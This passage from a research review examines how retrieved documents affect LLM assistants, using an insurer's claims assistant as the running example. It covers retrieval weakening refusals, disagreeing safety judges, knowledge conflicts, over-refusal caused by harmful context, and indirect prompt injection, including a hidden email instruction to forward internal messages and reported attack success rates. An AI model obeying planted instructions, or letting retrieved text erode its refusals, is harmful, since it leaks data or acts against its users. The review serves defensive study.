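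Relevance predicts when refusals fail but doesn't explain why. Yu and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first, which would explain the link with relevance, is that retrieved text may lead a model to treat its job as summarising information instead of judging whether to help. The second is that instructions to search and answer outweigh the safety instructions. Nobody has yet distinguished between the two explanations.

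Commitment to the task explains a smaller part of the effect, about 0.22 of the 0.86 points that retrieval added in experiments by Nawal and colleagues. This part also depends on relevance, falling by almost half when the pages were off-topic.

A harmless page can lead to a detailed harmful answer because the model can supply the details from its own knowledge. This doesn't explain why the model stopped refusing. The model's knowledge also isn't the only source of harmful content, because documents that contain the answer do more harm than any others.

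These explanations are compatible. A relevant document may make a harmful request look like an ordinary reading task, so the model starts to answer and fills any gaps from its own knowledge. This is plausible, but the only direct evidence of what happens inside a model comes from the two Qwen models.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree most about documents that are on the right subject but don't contain the answer. These documents raised harm in most of the models An and colleagues tested. Nawal and colleagues found that opposing pages raised harm in seven of eight models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a large increase only in Qwen.

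Much of this comes from the choice of models. Four of the eight models that Nawal and colleagues tested belong to the Qwen2.5 family. Opposing pages raised the average score by 0.70 points for those four and by 0.20 for the other four. Both studies tested Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, and documents of this kind did not reliably make either model more harmful in either study. A different mix of models could therefore have produced a figure much smaller than 25%.

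The questions and prompts probably also contributed. Many of An and colleagues' questions ask for a guide or a speech, which a model can write using loosely related material. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked for specific facts and told the models to use only the documents, so a model whose documents lacked the fact had an easy reason to decline. Nawal and colleagues asked for an answer "based on the content", which leaves more room for the model's own knowledge. Prompt wording can't explain everything, however, because allowing models to use their own knowledge made almost no difference in An and colleagues' experiments.

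### What counts as unsafe

Automated judges also disagree with one another. An and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 and HarmBench's own judge agreed on 85% of answers. The 15% they disagreed on is larger than the entire rise in Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers. An and colleagues used the same judge in every condition, so the rise is probably real, but another judge might have given 5% or 15% instead of 9.2%.

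Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three judges: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Llama Guard and WildGuard reached 0.66, while ShieldGemma's agreement with the other two was only 0.47 and 0.48. Overall, the judges flagged similar shares of the responses, between 14% and 20%, but they flagged different ones:

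| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Explosives | 25.0% | 33.8% | 24.0% |
| Hate speech | 15.5% | 16.5% | 25.0% |

ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, none of which seems to cover fraud. An insurer that used only this judge would conclude that its assistant almost never helps with fraud. But all three judges showed similar trends across the four conditions, so the comparisons between kinds of document are more reliable than any single rate.

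Counting refusals can mislead too. Yu and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B an embedding-based search much like the insurer's. Its refusals of the XSTest prompts fell from 97% to 68%, but its average safety score fell only from 4.83 to 4.59 out of 5, which suggests that many of the extra answers were harmless. On SafeArena, a set of harmful tasks for web agents, the change was much more serious, with refusals falling from 82% to 36% and the score from 4.65 to 3.54. Some of their bias tests ask questions such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries, and a model that answers with employment statistics it finds hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

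A business may also want some answers that a general test counts as unsafe. An and colleagues include tailored financial advice and the unauthorised practice of law among their unsafe categories, but they note that a system may be built to answer legal questions from a corpus of statutes. The insurer needs its own definition of an unsafe answer before it can learn much from these rates.

### Prompts, filters and training

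Adding safety instructions to the prompt helps some models and not others. Yu and colleagues told their search agents to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check their answers afterwards. On SafeArena, this raised one Llama web agent's refusal rate from 61% to 82%, which matched its rate without search. A Mistral web agent's refusal rate went from 57% to 55%. On XSTest, GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia refused less often with the instructions (76%) than without them (85%), though the margins of error overlap.

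Filtering documents misses most of the ones that can weaken refusals, because most of them aren't harmful in themselves. Llama Guard 3 flagged 19% of the opposing pages collected by Nawal and colleagues and 39% of the pages that directly provided what the request asked for. Filtering the answers worked much better, reducing harmful answers from 46.4% to 5.1% when the models fetched a page and from 24.6% to 3.6% when they had none. But it also wrongly flagged 21% to 25% of the answers given with a page.

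A provider can also train models for this setting. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that rewards a search agent for safe, useful answers and penalises it for unsafe search queries. The resulting agent gave over 90% fewer harmful answers than one trained only to be useful, and did about as well on ordinary questions. The models had only 3 and 7 billion weights, and the comparison agent's training had ignored safety. Still, the result suggests that models can keep refusing harmful requests when they use retrieval, if their training covers it.

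Stricter training has a drawback, since retrieved text can also cause unwanted refusals. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that harmful text in the context can make models refuse harmless questions. The effect depended on the model, the subject of the text, how the text was arranged and how much of it was harmful. The insurer's fraud chapter could therefore lead an assistant to help a forger, but also to refuse a handler who is checking an invoice. Testing only for harmful answers would miss the unwanted refusals.

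### Larger and newer models

Larger models lose less of their safety when they use retrieval, at least within one family, but they still lose some. Yu and colleagues tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 with Wikipedia search. On XSTest, the refusal rate fell from 99% to 68% in the smallest model (1 billion weights) and from 100% to 94% in the largest (27 billion). On SafeArena, it fell from 82% to 24% in the smallest and from 91% to 70% in the largest.

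Nawal and colleagues repeated their test of opposing pages on six models from commercial providers. Average scores rose by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers left out requests for copyrighted text because the opposing pages mostly discussed enforcement rather than the work in question. On those requests, opposing pages made four of the six models safer by 1.8 to 3.4 points. The exclusion is reasonable, but the copyright results mean that for some capable models, a page opposing the request can make an answer either more or less harmful, depending on the subject.

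Capable models may also refuse before they search. When given harmful requests and an optional tool for fetching pages, Qwen2.5-3B used the tool 85% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 27% and o4-mini 1.4%. This protection disappears if the insurer's software searches automatically and adds the passages it finds to every question.

A finished product can still do worse than a plain model. Yu and colleagues found that Operator, an OpenAI agent that could browse the web, refused 79% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 97% for a model without tools. Operator has many abilities besides retrieval and may not use the same underlying model, so the gap can't be attributed to search alone.

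The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, and most of them are small. Among more recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave no misaligned answers when Liu and colleagues showed them harmful documents, but the questions in that test were mostly harmless. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service, and they invite researchers with internal access to run the test. Judging by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini, well-trained current models probably lose little safety when they retrieve ordinary documents. But Gemini 2.5 Flash came out later than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was far more susceptible in the same experiment, which is a reason to test each model separately.

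## When retrieved facts contradict what the model learned

Retrieved documents can also contradict what a model learned in training, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. Businesses often want the model to follow the document, because the model's own knowledge is general and stops at the date of its training data. But documents can be wrong too, so how models resolve these conflicts affects the accuracy of an assistant's answers. It may not show how a model would respond to a document that contradicted its trained values.

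### Building and scoring a conflict

An experimenter first asks the model a question without any documents and records the answer. The experimenter then supplies a passage that supports a different answer, asks again, and counts how often the model gives each answer.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made their passages by swapping names. In one example, the original passage reported that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. After they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", the model still answered that the US had fought Germany. They scored models with the memorisation ratio:

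M = p₀ / (p₀ + pₛ)

Here p₀ is the share of questions on which the model gives its original answer, and pₛ is the share on which it gives the substitute from the passage. If a model gave the original answer to 30 of 100 questions, the substitute to 50 and something else to 20, M would be 30/(30 + 50), or 37.5%. M leaves out the other answers, so it can miss cases where the conflict merely confused the model.

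Longpre and colleagues counted ignoring the passage as a failure, and a model they had trained on news questions ignored it up to 75% of the time. But swapping names leaves inconsistencies that make a passage less convincing, such as a mention of the Washington Monument in a passage that makes London the capital of the United States. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, therefore had ChatGPT write a coherent passage for each false answer and discarded questions on which a model's own answer was unstable. Models were highly receptive to these passages when they had no other evidence. When they also received a passage supporting their original answer, they tended to keep that answer.

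### Three situations

Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that such results seem contradictory because researchers have compared different situations. The paper's experiments used five models and 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. For each question, a one-sentence document gave a false answer, such as the wrong director of a film.

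| Situation | What the model receives | Main predictor | How often models followed the false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single source | The false sentence and the question | Quality of the document | 98% to 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Competing sources | Its own answer from an earlier turn, then the false sentence and the question again | How well known the fact is | 85% for Claude, 84% for GPT-5.5 |
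| Source set by the task | An instruction to use only the document, or to use its own knowledge | The instruction | 100% when told to use the document, 6% to 71% when told to use its own knowledge |

In the competing situation, each one-unit increase in log-popularity lowered the odds that the model followed the document by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. Popularity means monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. If the logarithm is natural, a one-unit increase means about 2.7 times as many views.

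Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence at a rate of 0.846 for the least-viewed third of subjects, which gives odds of 0.846/0.154, or about 5.5 to 1. For the most-viewed third, the rate was 0.538 and the odds were 0.538/0.462, or about 1.2 to 1. The probability fell by 31 percentage points and the odds fell by nearly 80%. For Llama, each unit multiplies the odds by about 0.64. Starting from 5.5, three units lower the odds to 3.5, then 2.3, then 1.4, which correspond to probabilities of 78%, 69% and 59%.

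Popularity is probably only part of the explanation, because the models often didn't know the correct answer. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and Llama 49%. In a version of the test that reminded Llama of its earlier answer within a single message, Llama followed the false sentence 83% of the time when that answer had been wrong and 57% when it had been right. Some of the false sentences were also absurd, such as one that named an Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Removing the 60 questions on which Llama had not followed the document when shown only one weakened the popularity effect but did not eliminate it.

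The effect of the instruction is harder to dismiss. Shown the same false sentence, GPT-5.5 followed it every time when told to use only the document, but only 6% of the time when told that the document might contain errors and to rely on its own knowledge. Llama and DeepSeek V3 obeyed the second instruction much less well, at 51% and 71%. Many retrieval systems tell the model to answer only from the documents, and that instruction probably makes the model follow the documents in most conflicts, regardless of popularity.

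### Facts that change over time

Retrieval is most useful for facts that change, such as prices and deadlines, but it may update these least reliably. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes DynamicQA, a dataset that compares facts that never change with facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Contradictory passages were more persuasive for facts that never change. A fact's changeability predicted resistance to these passages more consistently than its popularity did.

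Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect, using the number of edits to a subject's entry in the database Wikidata, and found none. The two results are compatible because most of those questions were about stable facts, and edits to a film's whole entry are weak evidence of whether its director is in doubt. It is still unclear why changeable facts resist correction. The DynamicQA work dates from 2024, so current models may behave differently.

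Augenstein also warns that artificial tests exaggerate the problem. When her group studied real retrieved evidence, outright conflicts were rare, and models rejected the context less often than in tests with made-up passages. The models used direct, assertive text more and long documents less.

### Size, training and wording

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models, with up to 32 billion weights, on prompts that stated a falsehood, such as "The capital of Poland is London," and then asked about it. Larger models generally relied more on memory. Seventeen of the models were less likely to follow false statements about well-known countries than about lesser-known ones, but the largest, Qwen3-32B, showed no such effect. Every model followed the context more often when it was a coherent passage of about 120 tokens than when it was a single sentence, by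 a median of 19 percentage points. This supports Jeripity Venkata's claim, based on earlier studies, that document quality matters.

Post-training had no consistent effect on reliance on memory. It increased it by 21 points on average in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models and reduced it by 13 points in the Qwen3 models. A provider could therefore change how its model treats a customer's documents without intending to.

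Wording had the largest effect. Qwen3-14B never favoured the memorised capital when the prompt used a plain question-and-answer format, but did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country. These were raw text prompts without the chat format that finished products use, so a business assistant may be less sensitive to wording. Still, a single test question is a poor measure of how much a model relies on its documents.

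Stating the false fact twice instead of once also raised the rate at which Pythia models followed it, to between 85% and 97% at every size. The insurer's chunks overlap by half, so a search can easily return the same outdated sentence twice.

### Looking for a switch inside the model

If a particular component determined whether the model answered from memory or from the context, a provider could adjust that component directly. The obvious candidates are attention heads, small parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the one the model is processing. In 2024, Jin and colleagues reported that some heads mainly promote the memorised answer and others mainly promote the answer in the context. Researchers find such heads by setting one head's output to zero and measuring how the probabilities of the two answers change.

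Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that an attention head's role depends on the passage in the model's context. In Gemma-2B, they identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer when a single sentence contradicted what the model had learned. When the contradiction came in a coherent paragraph, removing one of these heads lowered that probability by 13 percentage points, and removing another lowered it by 17.

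Adjusting several heads at once was also unreliable. With coherent passages, the most effective single intervention raised the probability of the memorised answer from 3% to 12%, and the best three raised it to 24%, but the best ten raised it only to 14%. Each head works on what earlier layers have produced, so changing one can alter what later ones do. The arrangement of these heads also differs between models. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) gave models false statements about national customs. Blocking eight heads in the middle layers of a Llama model undid much of the statements' effect, but blocking eight heads in a Gemma model undid far less.

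Steering with a direction in the model's internal state seems to work better than steering with a head. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's average state at one layer for questions alone and for the same questions with a contradictory passage. They took the difference between the two averages and added a multiple of this vector to the state while the model was answering, a method called activation steering. A positive multiple pushes the model towards memory and a negative one towards the context. On a set of swapped-name questions, steering towards memory raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of memorised answers from 34% to 57%. Without refitting, the same vector raised the rate from 16% to 84% on a second dataset, but only from 36% to 39% on a third. Pushing towards memory also made the models less accurate on some questions that involved no conflict.

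This method needs access to the model's internal state, which customers of a commercial API don't have. Even for a provider, α only sets how much the model relies on documents in general, and someone still has to decide which ones it should rely on.

### A correct page and an outdated one

Suppose the insurer's manual contradicts the model on two points of law. When the provider trained the model, customers had six months to take a rejected claim to an ombudsman. The law now allows twelve, and the manual gives the new deadline. Another page, unrevised for years, lets the insurer reject a claim if the customer didn't volunteer a relevant fact, even if nobody asked for it. That rule was repealed long before the model was trained, and the model learned the current law. If the model followed the manual on both points, it would get the deadline right but apply a repealed disclosure rule.

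None of the predictors separates these cases, because both pages are coherent, official in tone and relevant to the question. An assistant told to use only the documents would probably follow both pages, and one told to prefer its own knowledge might reject both. If the manual is right in 90 of 100 such conflicts, always following it produces 10 wrong answers, while always trusting the model's memory produces 90. So following the documents is a sensible default for a well-kept manual but not for a neglected archive.

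If the manual is only half updated, the search could return the new deadline along with an old page that still gives six months. The results from Xie and colleagues suggest that the model would then favour the old page because it matches what the model learned in training. They tested models from 2023, but the insurer could easily run the same test on its own assistant. Deleting the old page would be safer than relying on the new one to outweigh it.

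The assistant could also follow the manual and point out the disagreement, so that a handler can check. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether five recent models do this. They chose questions on health, economics and psychology that every model could reliably answer, and wrote realistic documents supporting a wrong answer. In multiple-choice tests, only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in their answers, so a user who sees only the answer would miss some warnings.

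On more realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused. An outdated legal page is about as plausible as a false document can be, because it used to be true. However, Luo and colleagues used no system prompt, and an instruction to report disagreements might raise the flagging rates. Dating every page would also let the model and the handler check how old it is.

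### From facts to values

A document can contain a norm as well as a fact. A memo might tell handlers not to mention the ombudsman to customers, and a model can accept that this is the department's policy without following it.

The same experimental design could test this. A researcher would record what a model does without a document when honesty is at stake, supply a document that recommends the opposite, and count how often the model's behavior changes. A matched document with a false fact would allow a direct comparison. Very few such experiments exist, and the closest ones each test something slightly different.

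Arif and colleagues wrote 9,261 scenarios about social customs in 75 countries. In Indonesia, for example, people generally don't open gifts as soon as they receive them. When the prompt stated the opposite custom, the models' answers matched the real custom 32 to 47 percentage points less often than when the prompt only named the country. The models still contained the correct information, because when the researchers blocked the false statement inside Llama and Gemma, the right answer returned in more than 85% of the cases that the models could answer from the country's name.

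The presentation of the false custom made a large difference. The table shows how often the models' advice still matched the real one.

| How the prompt presented the false custom | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to a guide to local customs | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Stated without a source | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| Presented as a rumour | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
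| Followed by the user's doubt | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

These models resisted false statements about customs least when the statements came with the name of a source, as retrieved passages usually do. Fine-tuning on correct answers about each country made them resist even less. Adding examples in which the right response was to correct a false statement about a custom raised resistance to between 85% and 93%, including for countries that were not in the training data, but the models then followed true statements about customs slightly less often.

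These customs are norms, but they aren't the model's own. If the model advises opening a gift at once in Indonesia, it is mistaken about Indonesians, but any wish it has to be polite could be unchanged. The experiment is therefore still mostly about facts.

*ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) comes closer to testing models' values, but it doesn't give the models a document that opposes those values. It tested how 12 models apply honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. Doctors, for instance, may withhold information in rare cases where disclosing it would seriously harm the patient. Three of the tested models also served as judges, and the judges rated the recommended actions appropriate 95.9% of the time. This suggests that models can adjust how they apply a value to fit a profession's rules, and that such an adjustment is often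 correct. A test that sets documents against a model's values would have to distinguish documents that state a legitimate professional rule from those that merely recommend dishonesty.

Context can also change a model's answers to political and moral questions. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) argues that answers to controversial questions can take on the stance of the retrieved material. But an answer that reflects one-sided sources doesn't show that the model has adopted their values.

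Available evidence suggests that models adopt a document's factual claims much more readily than its norms. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed a lone false sentence 98% of the time, whereas in experiments by Liu and colleagues, a later Gemini model gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time after reading harmful advice presented as documents. The models and measures differ, so the size of the gap means little. The direction of the gap makes sense, though, because developers want models to update their facts from documents but have no comparable reason to want models to absorb the attitudes expressed in them.

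The predictors don't carry over to values either. A fact's popularity indicates how often it probably appeared in a model's training data, but nobody has an equivalent measure for the model's commitment to honesty. Even if a model resisted a document's norms, it might still behave unsafely, because ordinary pages can weaken refusals without recommending anything.

False facts can also cause harm without changing the model's values. An assistant trained to be honest and fair may still advise a handler to reject a valid claim because it treats the repealed disclosure rule as current law. Tests for deceptive or hostile answers would miss this failure. The insurer would be more likely to find it by asking questions whose answers its lawyers have recently checked.

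## Whether instructions inside retrieved text are obeyed

Documents contain instructions as well as facts. The insurer's manual tells handlers to ask for photographs of the damage, and the assistant should pass that on. A claimant's letter might contain a line telling any AI that reads it to recommend payment, and the assistant should ignore that. Planting such a line to redirect a model is called indirect prompt injection, while in a direct injection the attacker types the instruction into the chat. An injection works only if the model obeys the planted instruction, but ordinary documents can weaken refusals without containing any instruction.

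### Why the model has no built-in line

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. A well-written database program stores a customer's name as a value and never runs it as a command, whatever the name contains. A language model receives everything in its context, including commands and data, as a single input. The markers that show who sent each message are also tokens in that input, and they affect the model's behavior only because training has taught it to take account of them.

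Whether a sentence is an instruction can depend on what the user asked the assistant to do, not just on the sentence's wording. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, give the example of an assistant whose system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company. An outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released. If the user asks for a summary of new emails, the question is data, and a good summary reports that someone asked it. If the user asks the assistant to respond to new emails, the same question becomes a request, and answering it would break the company's rule.

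Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an attack in which a user asks the assistant only to summarize an inbox, but one email contains hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. If the attack succeeds, the assistant forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to.

The model has to work out whose instructions to follow, and on what matters, because software that deleted every sentence in retrieved text that looks like a command would also delete much of the claims manual.

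### How the instruction hierarchy works

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the higher-ranked source prevails when instructions conflict. The system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks tool results, which include retrieved passages if the model fetched them with a search tool. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* that OpenAI's published rules for its models define five levels of authority.

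Kariyappa and Suh write the ranking as

system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool

where ≻ means "outranks" and history is the earlier conversation. If I is the set of all instructions in the context, the ones the model should follow are

A = I \ {i ∈ I : some j ∈ I outranks i and conflicts with i}

The model should start with every instruction and drop any that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. Suppose the system prompt bans sharing details, the user asks for replies to new emails, and an outsider's email asks for the release date. The outsider's request conflicts with the ban, so the model should drop it and reply without giving the date.

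The hidden line about forwarding messages is a harder case because it doesn't contradict the user's request. The assistant could both summarise the inbox and forward the messages. Kariyappa and Suh therefore also count an instruction as conflicting if it goes beyond what the higher-ranked sources have authorised. To apply that rule, a model has to infer limits that the request doesn't state.

Models seem to find it difficult to ignore instructions in retrieved text. In informal tests with 96 trials of each kind, a tool result told the model either to include a code word in its answer or to give only the code word. Models complied 89% of the time when they could also answer the user's question, but only 34% of the time when they had to abandon it. Whether the request was calm or forceful made little difference. A harmless code word is a poor substitute for stolen data, so the 89% doesn't measure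 how often real attacks succeed. But real attackers usually want to go unnoticed, which is easier when the model still answers the user's question.

### Where the ranking fails

To obey the hierarchy, a model must identify the relevant instructions, determine which one takes priority, and follow it. Kariyappa and Suh tested three models on conflicts between a system prompt and a later user message. When a model gave the wrong response, they used its written reasoning to find the first step that failed.

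The models failed at different steps. On rules about formatting and wording, Qwen3.6-35B mostly prioritized the wrong instruction when the two conflicting instructions were close together. As more exchanges separated them, it more often overlooked the system prompt's rule. On safety conflicts, such as attempts to extract a protected code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly reasoned correctly but then broke the rule. In one test, a model noted that its response must not contain a secret access code, then rewrote its system prompt as pseudocode with the code included. These diagnoses are approximate because written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches an answer.

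A model can also recognise a conflict that it fails to resolve. In one test, Gemma-4-31B's system prompt allowed only English, and the user asked for French. The model kept to English 62% of the time when one exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. When the researchers asked it only whether the instructions conflicted, it was almost always right. All these conflicts were between the system prompt and the user, so they don't show how often models fail to recognise or resolve conflicts with retrieved text.

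When instructions conflict, a model can follow the wrong one because it misreads where an instruction came from. Some models make this mistake more often when text in a document imitates the markers that separate messages. The software around a model can also cause it. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, found that all six coding agents they tested could pass on text from a file or tool as though it came from the user or the system prompt. Even a model that applied the instruction hierarchy perfectly would then obey the outsider's instruction, because it arrived with the wrong label.

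A simple retrieval system can mislabel documents even without an attacker. If the software joins the instruction, the passages and the handler's question into a single user message, a claimant's letter has the same authority as the handler's question. Delivering the passages as tool results labels them correctly. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages among the behaviour changes that developers moving from Opus 5 should handle.

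Even correct labels are too coarse for most organisations. A memo from the insurer's head of claims, a team leader's note, a broker's email and a claimant's letter could all arrive as search results. The hierarchy puts all four at the lowest level and gives the model no reason to prefer the memo to the letter. The insurer can state its own ranking in the system prompt, but the model must apply one it did not learn in training.

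Zhang and colleagues tested whether models follow the higher-priority instruction when instructions conflict. They labelled each instruction in a prompt with one of up to 12 priority levels, and set 853 tasks in which the instructions conflicted openly and none were deceptive. Even the best models completed fewer than half of the tasks correctly, and GPT-5.4 completed about 40%. Accuracy fell as the number of levels rose. Writing the priorities in a different notation lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%.

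The 40% result sounds worse than it is because the scoring was strict. In the coding tasks, a model had to write working code and satisfy about six winning rules at once. A model that got each rule right 86% of the time, independently, would satisfy all six in about 40% of tasks (0.86⁶). Current models may therefore apply an unfamiliar ranking correctly most of the time. That could be good enough for sorting out contradictory memos, but an outsider who can try repeatedly needs the model to make only one mistake.

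### How often attacks succeed

In one public competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to get 13 leading models to carry out a harmful action without revealing it in their final response. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance.

Those models are no longer the newest. The security firm Gray Swan runs a continuing test built from attacks that people submitted to its public competitions. The version Anthropic reported in September 2026 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they tended to work on several models. An attack counts as successful if the model takes a harmful action that it can't reverse, such as leaking private data or sending money. The table shows an attacker's chance of succeeding within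 a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts, and most of the others failed between 24% and 53% of the time.

An attacker's chance of success rises substantially with the number of attempts. If each attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.996¹⁵, or about 5.8%. The measured rate was 4.8%, so repeated attempts helped the attacker almost as much as independent ones would have.

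The rate also depends on the choice of attacks. On an earlier version of the same test, Opus 5's rate was only 2.0% within 15 attempts, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's September report added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Comparing rates from different tests, or from different versions of one test, therefore can't establish which of two models is safer.

A fixed list of attacks also can't show what happens when an attacker adapts. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 57% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test far easier for attackers than real conditions, because real attackers usually can't practise on the system they are targeting, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

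All of those successful attacks were on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers when Anthropic's safety filters block a request to Fable 5.1. This happened with about 64% of the requests in the test. None of the attacks worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But the combined rate is what matters to someone using a coding assistant, because the older model's mistakes do just as much harm.

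The insurer's assistant is more like the tool-use scenarios in the fixed test. There, attackers had a 0.0% success rate against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts, and the older model answered fewer than 10% of requests. The attackers' success rate was 4.1% in scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen. An insurer that uses a recent Claude model to search documents and call a few tools therefore probably faces much less risk than the coding result suggests, at least from known attacks.

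In October 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 99.99% for resisting direct attacks and 97.13% for resisting indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the earlier GPT-5.6, which had a low failure rate for direct attacks and a higher one for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. Retrieval systems face indirect attacks, which succeed more often, but the size of the gap means little because the two kinds of attack use different material.

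### Actions and answers

Most of these tests count dramatic failures such as leaked files and unauthorised payments. An instruction in a repair estimate could cause a much less noticeable failure, such as a summary that doesn't mention the house had been empty.

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on two kinds of conflict. In some tests, a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt. In others, a user made a harmless request and a tool returned content containing a conflicting instruction. On average, the models followed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time, but followed the user's request over the tool's content only 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, so the averages describe few individual models well.

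When the instruction came from a tool, models were on average better at protecting information and refusing unauthorised actions than at preventing the instruction from altering their answers or disrupting the user's task. Several resisted instructions to take unauthorised actions more reliably than instructions to change the answer's language or factual content. This may be because a request for an unexpected payment looks suspicious, while instructions about wording and content are a normal part of many tasks.

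For the insurer, a distorted summary could be both more likely and harder to catch than an unauthorised payment. Software can require approval before the assistant sends a payment, but it can't as easily detect that a summary has left out a sentence from the estimate. The handler would have to read the estimate to check, and would lose the time the assistant was supposed to save.

### Overriding a task and overriding a value

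An injection can override the user's task or the model's trained values. If an email tells the assistant to forward a month of messages and it does, the injection has overridden the task. The assistant would forward them for a user who had the right to ask, so its mistake is obeying the wrong person. If an email asks for working malware and the assistant writes it, the injection has overridden a trained value, because the assistant should refuse that request from anyone.

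Both failures are alignment risks, but a task override can happen without any change in the model's values. An honest, helpful model could leak the messages because it believed its user wanted them forwarded.

The injection tests mostly measure whether injected text can override the user's task. An authorised user might also ask a model to send data, delete files or move money. Anthropic measures refusals separately, by having the user make the malicious request, and models can rank differently on the two kinds of test. Claude Opus 5 refused 93.75% of 112 malicious computer tasks, compared with 85.71% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1. But attackers succeeded more often against Opus 5 than against Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's test. This comparison is only suggestive, because the difference in refusals is about nine tasks and some of Fable 5.1's answers came from the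 older model. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a model that resists injection will also reliably refuse harmful requests.

Neither kind of test isolates cases where a document overrides the model's values. A researcher could do that by taking requests that a model reliably refuses from its user, planting them in retrieved passages, and counting how often the model complies. Compliance would show that the model follows instructions in a document that it would refuse from its user.

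There is some reason to expect that models rarely obey harmful requests planted in retrieved text. If a model refuses a request from the user, it should also refuse a planted request that it mistakes for the user's. But documents on the subject of a harmful request can weaken refusals even when they contain no instructions, and a planted request would usually come with such text. The experiments by Liu and colleagues also suggest a less direct route to harmful behavior, since an instruction to follow the pattern of harmful text made many of Gemini's responses misaligned.

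A task override may be harder to notice when reviewing logs later. A reviewer can recognize malware as harmful no matter who asked for it, but a forwarded email looks routine unless the reviewer also knows what the user requested. Overrides may also be harder to detect across sessions when a provider keeps few records.

### Outsiders' text in a private corpus

An attacker can publish a web page without anyone's permission, but a planted instruction reaches the insurer's assistant only if it gets into the insurer's files and the search then selects it. Staff write the claims manual, so planting an instruction there would take a dishonest employee or a stolen account.

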